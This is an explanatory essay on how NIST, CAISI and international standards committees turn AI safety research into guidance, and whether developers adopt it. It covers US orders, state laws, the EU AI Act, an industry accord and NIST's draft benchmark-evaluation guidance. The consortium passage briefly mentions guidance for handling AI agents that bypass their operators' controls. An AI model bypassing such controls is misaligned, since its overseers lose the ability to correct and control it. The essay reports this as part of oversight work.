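# Standards bodies in public AI safety strategy: how NIST and its counterparts turn research into guidance, and whether developers change what they do

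## What standards bodies do and what it means for a standard to work

Standards bodies write technical documents that specify how to make, test, describe or manage something. Their documents cover water pipes, Wi-Fi and food safety, and since about 2017 international committees have also been writing them for artificial intelligence. Governments concerned about the risks of AI rely a good deal on standards bodies because legislatures rarely have the expertise to specify how a developer should test a model. They ask a public measurement agency to turn research into guidance. In the United States that agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Committees of engineers, company staff, officials and civil society groups also negotiate formal standards on the same subjects. Most of the resulting documents are voluntary, so their value for safety depends on whether developers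 read them and what they do in response.

### A standard, and three things that resemble one

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2004), which they confirmed as current in February 2026. It defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. Consensus means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, so it does not require unanimity. A standard must also be for common and repeated use, which excludes, for instance, the specification for a single purchase, and it must aim at the "optimum degree of order in a given context".

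A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because much of the science of testing AI systems is unsettled. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warns that a standard written ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent, and that a standard is useless if it arrives after the technology has moved on.

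People use the word "standard" loosely, and the profession's own terms don't always make the meaning clearer. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), uses "normative document" as a generic term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. The differences are easier to see by following one piece of advice through several documents. The example used here is the advice that anyone who publishes an AI model's test score should also publish how uncertain that score is.

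If a joint ISO and IEC committee agrees on that sentence and the two organisations approve it, it becomes part of a consensus standard. Competitors, officials and outside experts have had the chance to object, and nobody can change the wording without going back through the committee. The process takes a long time. Companies then adopt the standard if they find it useful, or if a customer or a law requires it.

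NIST could publish the same sentence sooner in a guideline, which is advice on how to carry out a task. It could also put the sentence in a framework, an organised list of outcomes or activities that an organisation adapts to its own circumstances. NIST consults widely on such documents but decides the final wording itself. It says that guidelines and technical reports appear faster than standards, are less prescriptive and typically represent a less thorough consensus, though they may later become the basis of a standard. The best-known such document in this field is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. Many people call it a standard, but NIST describes it as voluntary guidance.

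A regulation differs from a voluntary standard in that a public authority issues it and has the legal power to penalise companies that ignore it. But a voluntary standard can become compulsory without any change to its text. US federal agencies can write a binding rule that refers to a standard published elsewhere, a technique NIST describes as "incorporation by reference", and anyone the rule covers must then follow that standard.

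Finally, the sentence about uncertainty might appear in a developer's own safety policy, which sets out, for example, which tests a model must undergo before release and which results call for extra safeguards. The policy can be more specific than any standard because the company knows its own models. But no outsider had to agree to it, and unless a law or contract restricts the company, it decides what counts as compliance and can rewrite the policy when it likes.

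### NIST and the bodies around it

NIST dates from 1901. It is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce and the country's national measurement institute, as the online guide *U.S. Standards System* explains. Much of its work concerns physical measurement. *Additional Review and Coordination Could Help Meet Measurement Service Needs* (2018), a report from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the examples of calibrating manufacturing equipment and supplying reference materials for testing. Here a "standard" is often a physical object that a laboratory checks its instruments against. The standards at issue in AI policy are written documents, and NIST has much less authority over those than its name suggests.

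The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tasks NIST with coordinating the government's technical standards work with that of the private sector. NIST advises other federal agencies on their standards work but does not control it. Under the U.S. Code, its functions include working with industry, other governments and private organisations to establish codes, specifications and voluntary consensus standards. NIST's policy is to support the use of voluntary consensus standards instead of standards the government writes only for itself.

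NIST coordinates federal agencies' work on AI standards, takes part in drafting, and tries to get the content of the AI RMF into international standards. It does this partly through "crosswalks", documents that match parts of the framework to parts of an ISO/IEC text or another set of principles. NIST's web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026), takes its current title from the term US agencies use for AI. It describes work on research, testing, guidelines and standards, and best practice. One NIST unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known as CAISSI by October 2026), also tests AI models itself.

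Standards development organisations produce the formal standards. The United States has hundreds of these organisations, which are mainly private, and most do no work on AI. NIST stresses that the federal government is one participant among many in their committees. Some other governments play a larger part by directing the writing of particular standards, paying for national delegations and hosting meetings.

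Three such bodies matter most for AI:

- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and according to ISO it has existed since 2017, with the American National Standards Institute, a private body, as its secretariat.
- **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, and it cooperates with SC 42 under an arrangement that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) calls the Vienna agreement.
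- **IEEE**, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional society that also publishes standards and has formal liaison status with SC 42.

These committees' choice of topics limits what their documents can change. By NIST's count, SC 42 had published 28 projects by June 2024 and had 33 more in progress. Only seven of the 61 focused on measurement, and none dealt with monitoring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. Many of the published documents cover concepts and governance, such as management systems and risk guidance. A developer could fully follow a governance standard and still have no agreed method for finding out whether a particular model is dangerous.

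AI developers also lack an incentive to follow standards that makers of many other products have. A router that departs from the Wi-Fi standard will not connect to other people's laptops, so its maker quickly discovers the problem and has every reason to fix it. AI systems, as NIST points out, often need no shared interface or protocol to work. Standards for them therefore tend to trail the technology, and they serve to define terms, set norms for risk management and make measurements comparable. A model runs just as well if its developer ignores these standards, so any claim that developers have adopted them needs evidence.

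### Checking a coffee pot

Somebody has to establish whether a product or a company meets a standard, a task known as conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, sets out its vocabulary. One of its examples is an electric coffee pot. If buyers want confidence that the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers only the cord is not enough, however carefully a laboratory tests the cord, because the heating element can injure them too.

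If the standard covers the whole pot, a laboratory runs the prescribed tests and writes a report. The laboratory may belong to the manufacturer or be independent. Its report is evidence, but someone still has to declare that the pot meets the standard. If the manufacturer does so, this is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps note that such declarations suit cases where a fault would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. If an independent body reviews the evidence and makes the declaration, this is called certification. The certifier may later test more pots taken from shop shelves, which is called surveillance.

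Accreditation is meant to give buyers a reason to trust the certifier. Another independent body examines whether the certifier or laboratory is competent and attests that it is. Because this chain of checks has to end somewhere, accreditation bodies declare their own conformity and, in some systems, submit to examination by their peers.

Certification can also cover how a company runs its factory instead of the pot it makes. A certificate for a management system, such as the quality system in ISO 9001, shows that the company runs its processes in a certain way, not that the heating element is safe. Similarly, a company can be certified for how it manages AI risk without anyone outside the company having tested its models. In 2024 NIST still listed conformity assessment for AI among the topics that need more scientific work before standardisation.

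### From a published document to less harm

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) treats adoption as the main outcome to measure. But "adoption" covers several events, some of which can happen without the others. For a document to reduce harm in the way its sponsors hope, a body must publish it; developers must know of it, declare that they follow it, and change their work; and harm or error must fall as a result.

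A hypothetical example shows how each of these links can hold while the next one fails. A developer gives a model 200 hacking tasks, and it completes 34, or 17 per cent. The company's safety policy calls for extra safeguards at 20 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error of the score is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 22 per cent. The score is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it. In this example, a guideline advises developers to publish the interval.

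NIST may publish the guideline without the engineers who run the hacking tests ever hearing of it. Or the head of testing may read it and think it sensible, but the company's lawyers will not commit to it in public. The company may list the guideline among those it follows, then report its next model's score as 17 per cent without an interval. Or the report may give the full interval, but the committee that decides on the release still compares 17 with 20 and adds no safeguards. Even a committee that takes the interval seriously may go wrong, because the interval covers only chance variation in the sample. If the testers gave the model poor tools and it could have done far better with good ones, the whole range is too low.

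Much of the later evidence depends on the distinction between declared and substantive adoption. Declared adoption is an organisation's statement that it follows a standard. Substantive adoption is a change in how it builds, tests or releases systems because of the standard. The company that lists the guideline but prints the bare score has declared adoption without making the change, which is called decoupling. The reverse also happens. An engineer may start printing intervals after reading the guideline, and the company may never mention the source. Counting public declarations will overrate the first company and miss the second.

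The words "because of the standard" imply a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. The developer might have printed intervals anyway, because customers were asking for them or a newly hired statistician insisted. In that case the company's practice matches the guideline, but the guideline didn't cause it. Without the standard, there might also have been a rival document on the same subject.

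NIST reports that most standards development organisations do not track what happens to a standard after they finish it, though many would like to. Some can count downloads or sales, but these are "at best loose proxies" for use. Other kinds of evidence cover later steps between a standard's publication and its effects, but each has its own weakness.

| Kind of evidence | Where in the chain it bears | Chief weakness |
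|---|---|---|
| Theories of developers' incentives | Predict where the chain will break | Contain no observation of what developers did |
| Download and citation counts | Awareness | People download documents they never use |
| Surveys and interviews | Awareness, declaration, reported changes in work, and the reasons for them | Respondents may flatter their employers |
| Developers' published policies and test reports | Declaration; changed work where the report displays it | Unannounced changes and internal decisions stay out of sight |
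| An agency's own tests of a product | Faults in the product, and whether the developer repairs them | A repair may owe more to the test than to any published document |
| Studies with a comparison group | Whichever link the researchers measured, and the counterfactual | Firms that choose to adopt may have differed from the rest beforehand |

Reporting uncertainty is a convenient example partly because outsiders can check whether a model report includes an uncertainty interval. Much of what AI guidance recommends is harder to check. Outsiders can see little evidence of whether a risk officer really has the power to halt a release, or whether anyone reads the incident log. Published records can usually confirm only that a company says it follows such practices. Evidence that the company changed what it does has to come from people inside it or from an examiner it lets in.

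## How governments use standards agencies and tie legal consequences to their work

Developers have little commercial reason to follow AI standards, but governments can give them a legal one. A government can buy only from companies that follow a framework, protect those companies in court, or require developers to publish how they use standards. It also decides how much money and independence its standards agency has. The United States has tried most of these measures since 2019 and has repeatedly changed its agency's instructions.

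### The US strategy in its documents

In February 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. In August, NIST published *U.S. Leadership in AI* under that order, a plan for federal involvement in technical standards. NIST listed nine areas that needed AI standards, including terminology, performance testing, risk management and safety, and recommended better coordination between agencies and more research on how to measure trustworthiness. The plan gave NIST no new authority, and much of it recommended that agencies do more of what they already did.

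Congress then required NIST, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to develop a voluntary risk-management framework for trustworthy AI within two years and to update it periodically. The Act became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, and NIST released the framework, the AI RMF, in January 2023. A president can influence what the framework contains, but only Congress can end NIST's obligation to have one, because that obligation is in a statute.

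Congress did not write the US AI Safety Institute into law, though it set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. The Biden administration had announced the institute in November 2023, days after an executive order on AI safety, and placed it inside NIST to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that the AI RMF remained in force as voluntary guidance. The institute also continued, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

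Despite its new name, CAISI kept much of its mandate, including the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests of cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list doesn't include protecting the public from dangerous models, but CAISI was still testing for dangerous capabilities and chaired a taskforce on them with members from the security, energy and health agencies.

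The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST much more to do, naming it in over 25 of more than 90 recommended actions. Some of these continue NIST's usual measurement work, such as developing the science of AI evaluation and publishing guidance so that federal agencies can test AI systems themselves. Others concern security, including technical standards for high-security data centres. A few are openly political, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, and researching whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan could not fund this work, because only Congress can appropriate money. The centre's budget had not grown with its workload by November 2026, when its allocation was $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

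NIST had also founded a consortium around the Safety Institute, to which more than 290 organisations now belong. It was originally meant to develop measurement methods that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The Action Plan described its purpose in nearly the same words, but replaced that phrase with "the development of AI". NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, and by October ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, was calling it the NIST SI Consortium. Its stated purpose had narrowed, but it was still doing safety work. One of its task groups had just commented on guidance for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls.

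On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". At first, only the name changed. The passages reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* define the new term using the 2020 Act's definition of artificial intelligence. NIST had retitled its AI web page by the next day, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition, which could change which systems federal AI laws cover if Congress adopted it.

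### A security focus or a loss of independence

In June 2026, Trump also changed who directs the government's testing of models by signing an order on advanced AI and security. The order requires the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The three agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. The order gives NIST instructions too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), but the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive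 Order*).

Administration officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials objected because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director has been acting head since then. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White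 House. The Associated Press reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics think these events politicised the agency. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It also reports that CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took action against it, and that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that under the new arrangement officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, though nobody has publicly shown that officials changed a finding.

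Others think the centre is too small. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding gap at about eight times. Transformer also found that what OpenAI and Anthropic published about several of their 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI contributes less, but it may understate the American contribution, since CAISI's agreements provide for sharing test results with developers confidentially.

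The administration's defenders also have a reasonable case. Publishing the details of a hacking test can help attackers work out what the government can detect, and Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that secrecy helps prevent this. A White House official, quoted in the report that CNA relayed, blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

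There is also an argument for emphasizing adoption. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, NIST reasons that companies will hold back from using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, if they can't rely on them or connect them to other software. On this view, work on agent security also promotes adoption. The two aims can still conflict. Publishing a test result that shows a popular type of agent is unsafe serves security but slows adoption, at least for a while.

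The centre stopped publishing assessments of particular models but continued to publish other work, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for dealing with incidents during AI training and evaluation. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

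The evidence that the centre lost independence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lost technical skill. The missing assessments still matter for standards work, because outsiders can judge a recommended test method more easily if they can see what the agency found when it used the method on a real model.

Much of this was possible because the centre exists at the administration's discretion. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not require developers to follow its advice.

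### Purchasing rules

A government can require its suppliers to follow standards that its standards agency can only recommend. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their work, including purchasing, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. When a contract requires a standard, companies that want the contract have a commercial reason to comply.

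In April 2025, the White House budget office set minimum practices for agencies using "high-impact" AI systems, broadly those that drive decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the system falls short, they must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. These duties fall on the agency, but it needs information from the supplier to meet them and can demand that information in the contract. The supplier then has to satisfy the agency and can't rely on a legal presumption that its product is good enough.

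The AI RMF has a less formal role in purchasing. Dhiman describes it as an increasingly expected baseline in federal procurement, which is weaker than requiring every bidder to follow it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has also partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, to work out how to evaluate AI systems. If that work produces usable tests, buyers could compare results instead of relying on suppliers' descriptions of their own processes.

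Purchasing rules can also ignore standards. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a rule would exclude these models because of their origin, however well they did in tests.

### State laws that reward or require the use of standards

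Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and it offered them a defence in court. For example, if the state attorney general sued a company because its hiring tool unfairly rejected older applicants, the company could defend itself by showing that it had discovered and cured the problem through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it "is otherwise in compliance with" a recognised risk-management framework. Recognised frameworks included the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The statute placed the burden of proof on the company.

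Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to Dhiman. The AI company xAI had challenged it in court, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department intervened in the case.

Texas has a narrower defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act prohibits particular uses of AI, such as developing a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can escape liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. The attorney general must overcome a presumption that the defendant used reasonable care. The defendant would then ordinarily have to prove the facts its defence depends on.

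So in the hiring example, either law would have protected a company only if it had both adopted a framework and found the problem itself. This condition is sensible because it rewards companies for looking for faults, rather than for adopting a framework without using it.

It is harder to settle what "compliance" means. No certificate exists for the AI RMF, and a court would have to decide how much of such an adaptable document a company must follow. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to present as evidence, though the hiring tool could still be unfair. Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, the conditions of the Texas defence change without a vote in Texas if NIST rewrites the profile on instructions from the White House.

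California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but offers no legal defence. It applies to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause does not name a standard or require the company to adopt one.

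SB 53 requires more than declared adoption. The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the law prohibits materially false statements about that compliance. If a company writes that it follows NIST's testing guidance and then does not, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state would have to prove the breach, which requires knowing what happened inside the company. A cautious lawyer may also advise the company to describe its use of standards vaguely, since a vague promise is harder to break.

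Laws on outside auditors are meant to help outsiders see inside AI developers. Illinois has passed an audit law, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Such laws increase the need for agreed test methods, because two competent auditors using different criteria can disagree about the same developer. It is uncertain how long these state rules will last. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws in favour of a federal framework.

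### The European route from request to presumption

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's system is presumed to meet the law if the company follows the right standard. The hiring tool would count as high-risk, so it must be accurate and robust and allow human oversight. Technical standards, rather than the Act itself, are supposed to specify how to measure these properties, and they acquire legal force in several steps.

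In May 2023 the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission then assesses whether the finished standard meets its request and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the document is an ordinary voluntary standard.

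After publication, a system that conforms to the standard is "presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The company still has to show that it followed the standard, but once it has, an authority that believes the hiring tool breaks the law must rebut the presumption. A company may use its own methods instead, but then it must show, without the presumption, that they satisfy the Act. For some biometric systems, a provider may assess itself only if it has applied the standards. Otherwise it must bring in an outside assessment body.

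An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this benefit because, as Dhiman explains, the Act regulates particular systems and the companies that sell or use them. A certified company may still have to prove nearly everything the Act requires of its hiring tool.

The AI standards are well behind schedule. The committee missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The legal duties were due to start in August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the documents meant to explain how.

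The EU chose to postpone the duties. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on it in May 2026. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The slow pace of a technical committee therefore contributed to delaying part of a binding law by more than a year. If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. A separate Code of Practice fills some of the gap for developers of general-purpose models.

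Critics have also complained about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. The complaint is stronger in Europe because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Deciding how much bias to accept in a hiring tool is partly a political choice, and engineers employed by the industry have no mandate to make it.

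Defenders of the system reply that companies employ most of the people who know how to build and test AI. National bodies, not individual companies, cast the formal votes. EU rules also provide for groups representing consumers, workers and environmental interests to take part, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. I don't think these safeguards fully answer the complaint, because small organisations can rarely afford to send someone to years of meetings. But a count of members shows only who could have shaped the text. To show that companies weakened a standard, someone would have to compare successive drafts with the comments that changed them.

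### Britain and China

In Britain, several bodies divide the work that NIST combines. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models. The British Standards Institution, a private body with a royal charter, runs the committees that agree British positions on international and European standards. The National Physical Laboratory does the measurement science.

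Like CAISI, the AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer suggests that it has more influence within government because it works with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. This access doesn't depend on whether anyone adopts a standard. The disadvantage is that British testers can issue advice based on what they learn, but they have to persuade a separate committee to include it in a standard. CAISSI could draw on its own tests of frontier models when it wrote its October guidance on incidents.

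China goes furthest in making standards compulsory. Its Standardisation Law divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. In September 2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect. A regulation issued alongside it requires both labels that users can see and information embedded in the file, and the standard specifies how to make them.

A separate recommended standard covers the security of generative AI services, including checks on training data and on a model's answers. Although the standard is labelled "recommended", regulators relied on an earlier version of these requirements when they reviewed services before public launch, so a developer that wants to launch has good reason to comply. Compulsion of this kind can change what developers do, but its value for safety depends on what the standard contains. The Chinese requirements cover politically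 forbidden content as well as dangers that most governments would recognise.

### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

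The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's brief promise that the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices". Whatever they agree on won't be a formal standard unless a recognised body approves it. It may still be useful, since these companies know more than most about how their models fail. But six companies meeting among themselves have an obvious interest in choosing practices they already follow.

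The auditing clause has a similar gap. Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A developer could set a very high threshold for dangerous hacking ability, check every model against it and pass the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Without these, clean reports on different companies can't easily be compared. The reports go to the company's own board committee, and AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press points out.

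The accord is not enforceable as law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but he described its task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time.

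The June order explicitly rules out using its early-access framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, Tech Policy Press reports. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would reverse this for the most powerful models. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access before release, the review would last 30 days with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

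## How measurement research becomes guidance on testing AI systems

Pre-release reviews, audits and purchasing rules all depend on tests whose results outsiders can interpret. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, on one common kind of test, the automated benchmark evaluation of language models. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers, and an evaluation is automated when software gives the model the questions and scores its answers. By late November AI 800-2 had gone through most of the public stages of NIST's process but had apparently not reached the last one.

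### From research to a public draft

NIST's guidance usually starts with research. For AI 800-2, NIST drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with leading American organisations and on its own wider work in measurement science, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. For a November draft about attacks on AI systems, NIST (2026) combined its staff's research with a literature review and conversations with outside experts. Some projects are partly intended to supply material for later documents. In March 2026 CAISI announced a collaboration with OpenMined, whose software lets evaluators test a system while its developer and the owners of the test data keep their information private. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards, such as those for measuring whether AI makes workers more productive.

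Before drafting guidance, NIST may publish a short concept paper or a request for information, a list of questions that anyone can answer. Its February 2026 concept paper on how to identify AI agents and control their access to data drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that those responses shaped the ten design principles NIST released in October. The project also shares its findings with standards development organisations.

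NIST may also hold a workshop. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended one on managing AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report. The report lists gaps in current practice, and its proposals include updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. NIST can learn from such a workshop what practitioners find difficult, though attendees are probably more interested in the subject than most of those who would have to use the guidance.

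Not every document goes through all these stages, but nearly all important ones go through a public draft. NIST labels the first version "ipd", for initial public draft, and may issue a second or final public draft before it publishes the finished document. It released the initial draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. It asked which practices were most useful, what was missing, and which practices were already established rather than just emerging. The last question was sensible, because recommending a practice that good testers already follow requires less evidence than recommending a new one.

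Several commenters wanted a broader document. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand the work. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommended treating a model's behavioural safety separately from its capabilities. It also asked NIST to address tests done for certification and to bear in mind that insurers and other non-technical readers increasingly rely on the results.

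The effect of the comments isn't yet known, because NIST appears not to have published a final version by late November 2026, almost eight months after the comment period closed. In July, guidance on automated testing from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the initial draft. Even when a final version appears, outsiders will struggle to trace changes to particular comments, because NIST said it did not plan to publish them. Some groups posted their own letters, but outsiders can't read the ones developers sent privately to see whether companies asked for weaker practices.

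NIST has handled other drafts more openly. According to its *Guidelines* (2024), people could comment on the second draft of AI 800-1, which covers preventing the misuse of powerful models, through a numbered docket on the government's regulations website. For AI 200-2, another draft on evaluation from August 2026, NIST said it might release the comments and might use AI tools to help summarise them.

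A long wait after a draft is not unusual either. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in 2024 and the second in January 2025, and still listed it as a draft in March 2026. CAISI lost two directors in the four months after comments closed on AI 800-2. The turnover may have slowed the work, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Testers can use a draft before it is final. The NAAIMES guidance refers readers to other documents, including the draft AI 800-2, for most of the special problems of testing AI agents. This helps the draft reach people, but it makes the guideline's effect harder to study later. A researcher who compared developers' reports before and after the final version would count early readers of the draft as not yet having seen the guidance.

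### Zero drafts

NIST can also offer its work to a standards development organisation. Its committee usually begins with a proposal, and members may spend a long time agreeing what the standard should cover before they argue about its wording. In 2025 NIST started a pilot project to shorten these early discussions of scope with what it calls "zero drafts".

NIST chooses a subject, collects suggestions and publishes an outline for comment. It then writes a fuller text, called a zero draft, and submits it to a standards development organisation as a starting point. The organisation's committee can rewrite or reject it.

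One of the subjects is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation that it suits its intended use. NIST's outline would have an organisation set out its objectives, derive requirements from them and only then choose its methods. NIST acknowledges in the outline that some properties can be tested in theory but not in practice. A standard along these lines would help an organisation decide whether it needed a benchmark at all, whereas in AI 800-2 NIST assumes that it does and explains how to use one.

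A zero draft gives people a concrete text to respond to, which is usually faster than writing one together, and lets a small organisation with nobody on the committee email comments on an outline. But the slowest part of standards work is often getting competitors and governments to agree, and a zero draft does not remove their disagreements. A first draft also tends to influence what a committee discusses. If NIST leaves a subject out, somebody has to make the case for adding it. Delegates from other countries may also object to starting with an American government text. Whether the method saves time will become clear only when standards that began as zero drafts have gone through the whole process.

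### What AI 800-2 asks testers to do

AI 800-2 is mainly for the technical staff who run tests, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside evaluator. It groups its practices into three stages.

*NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should first write down how they will use the results and which underlying ability they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that fits. This is meant to keep them from accurately measuring the wrong thing.

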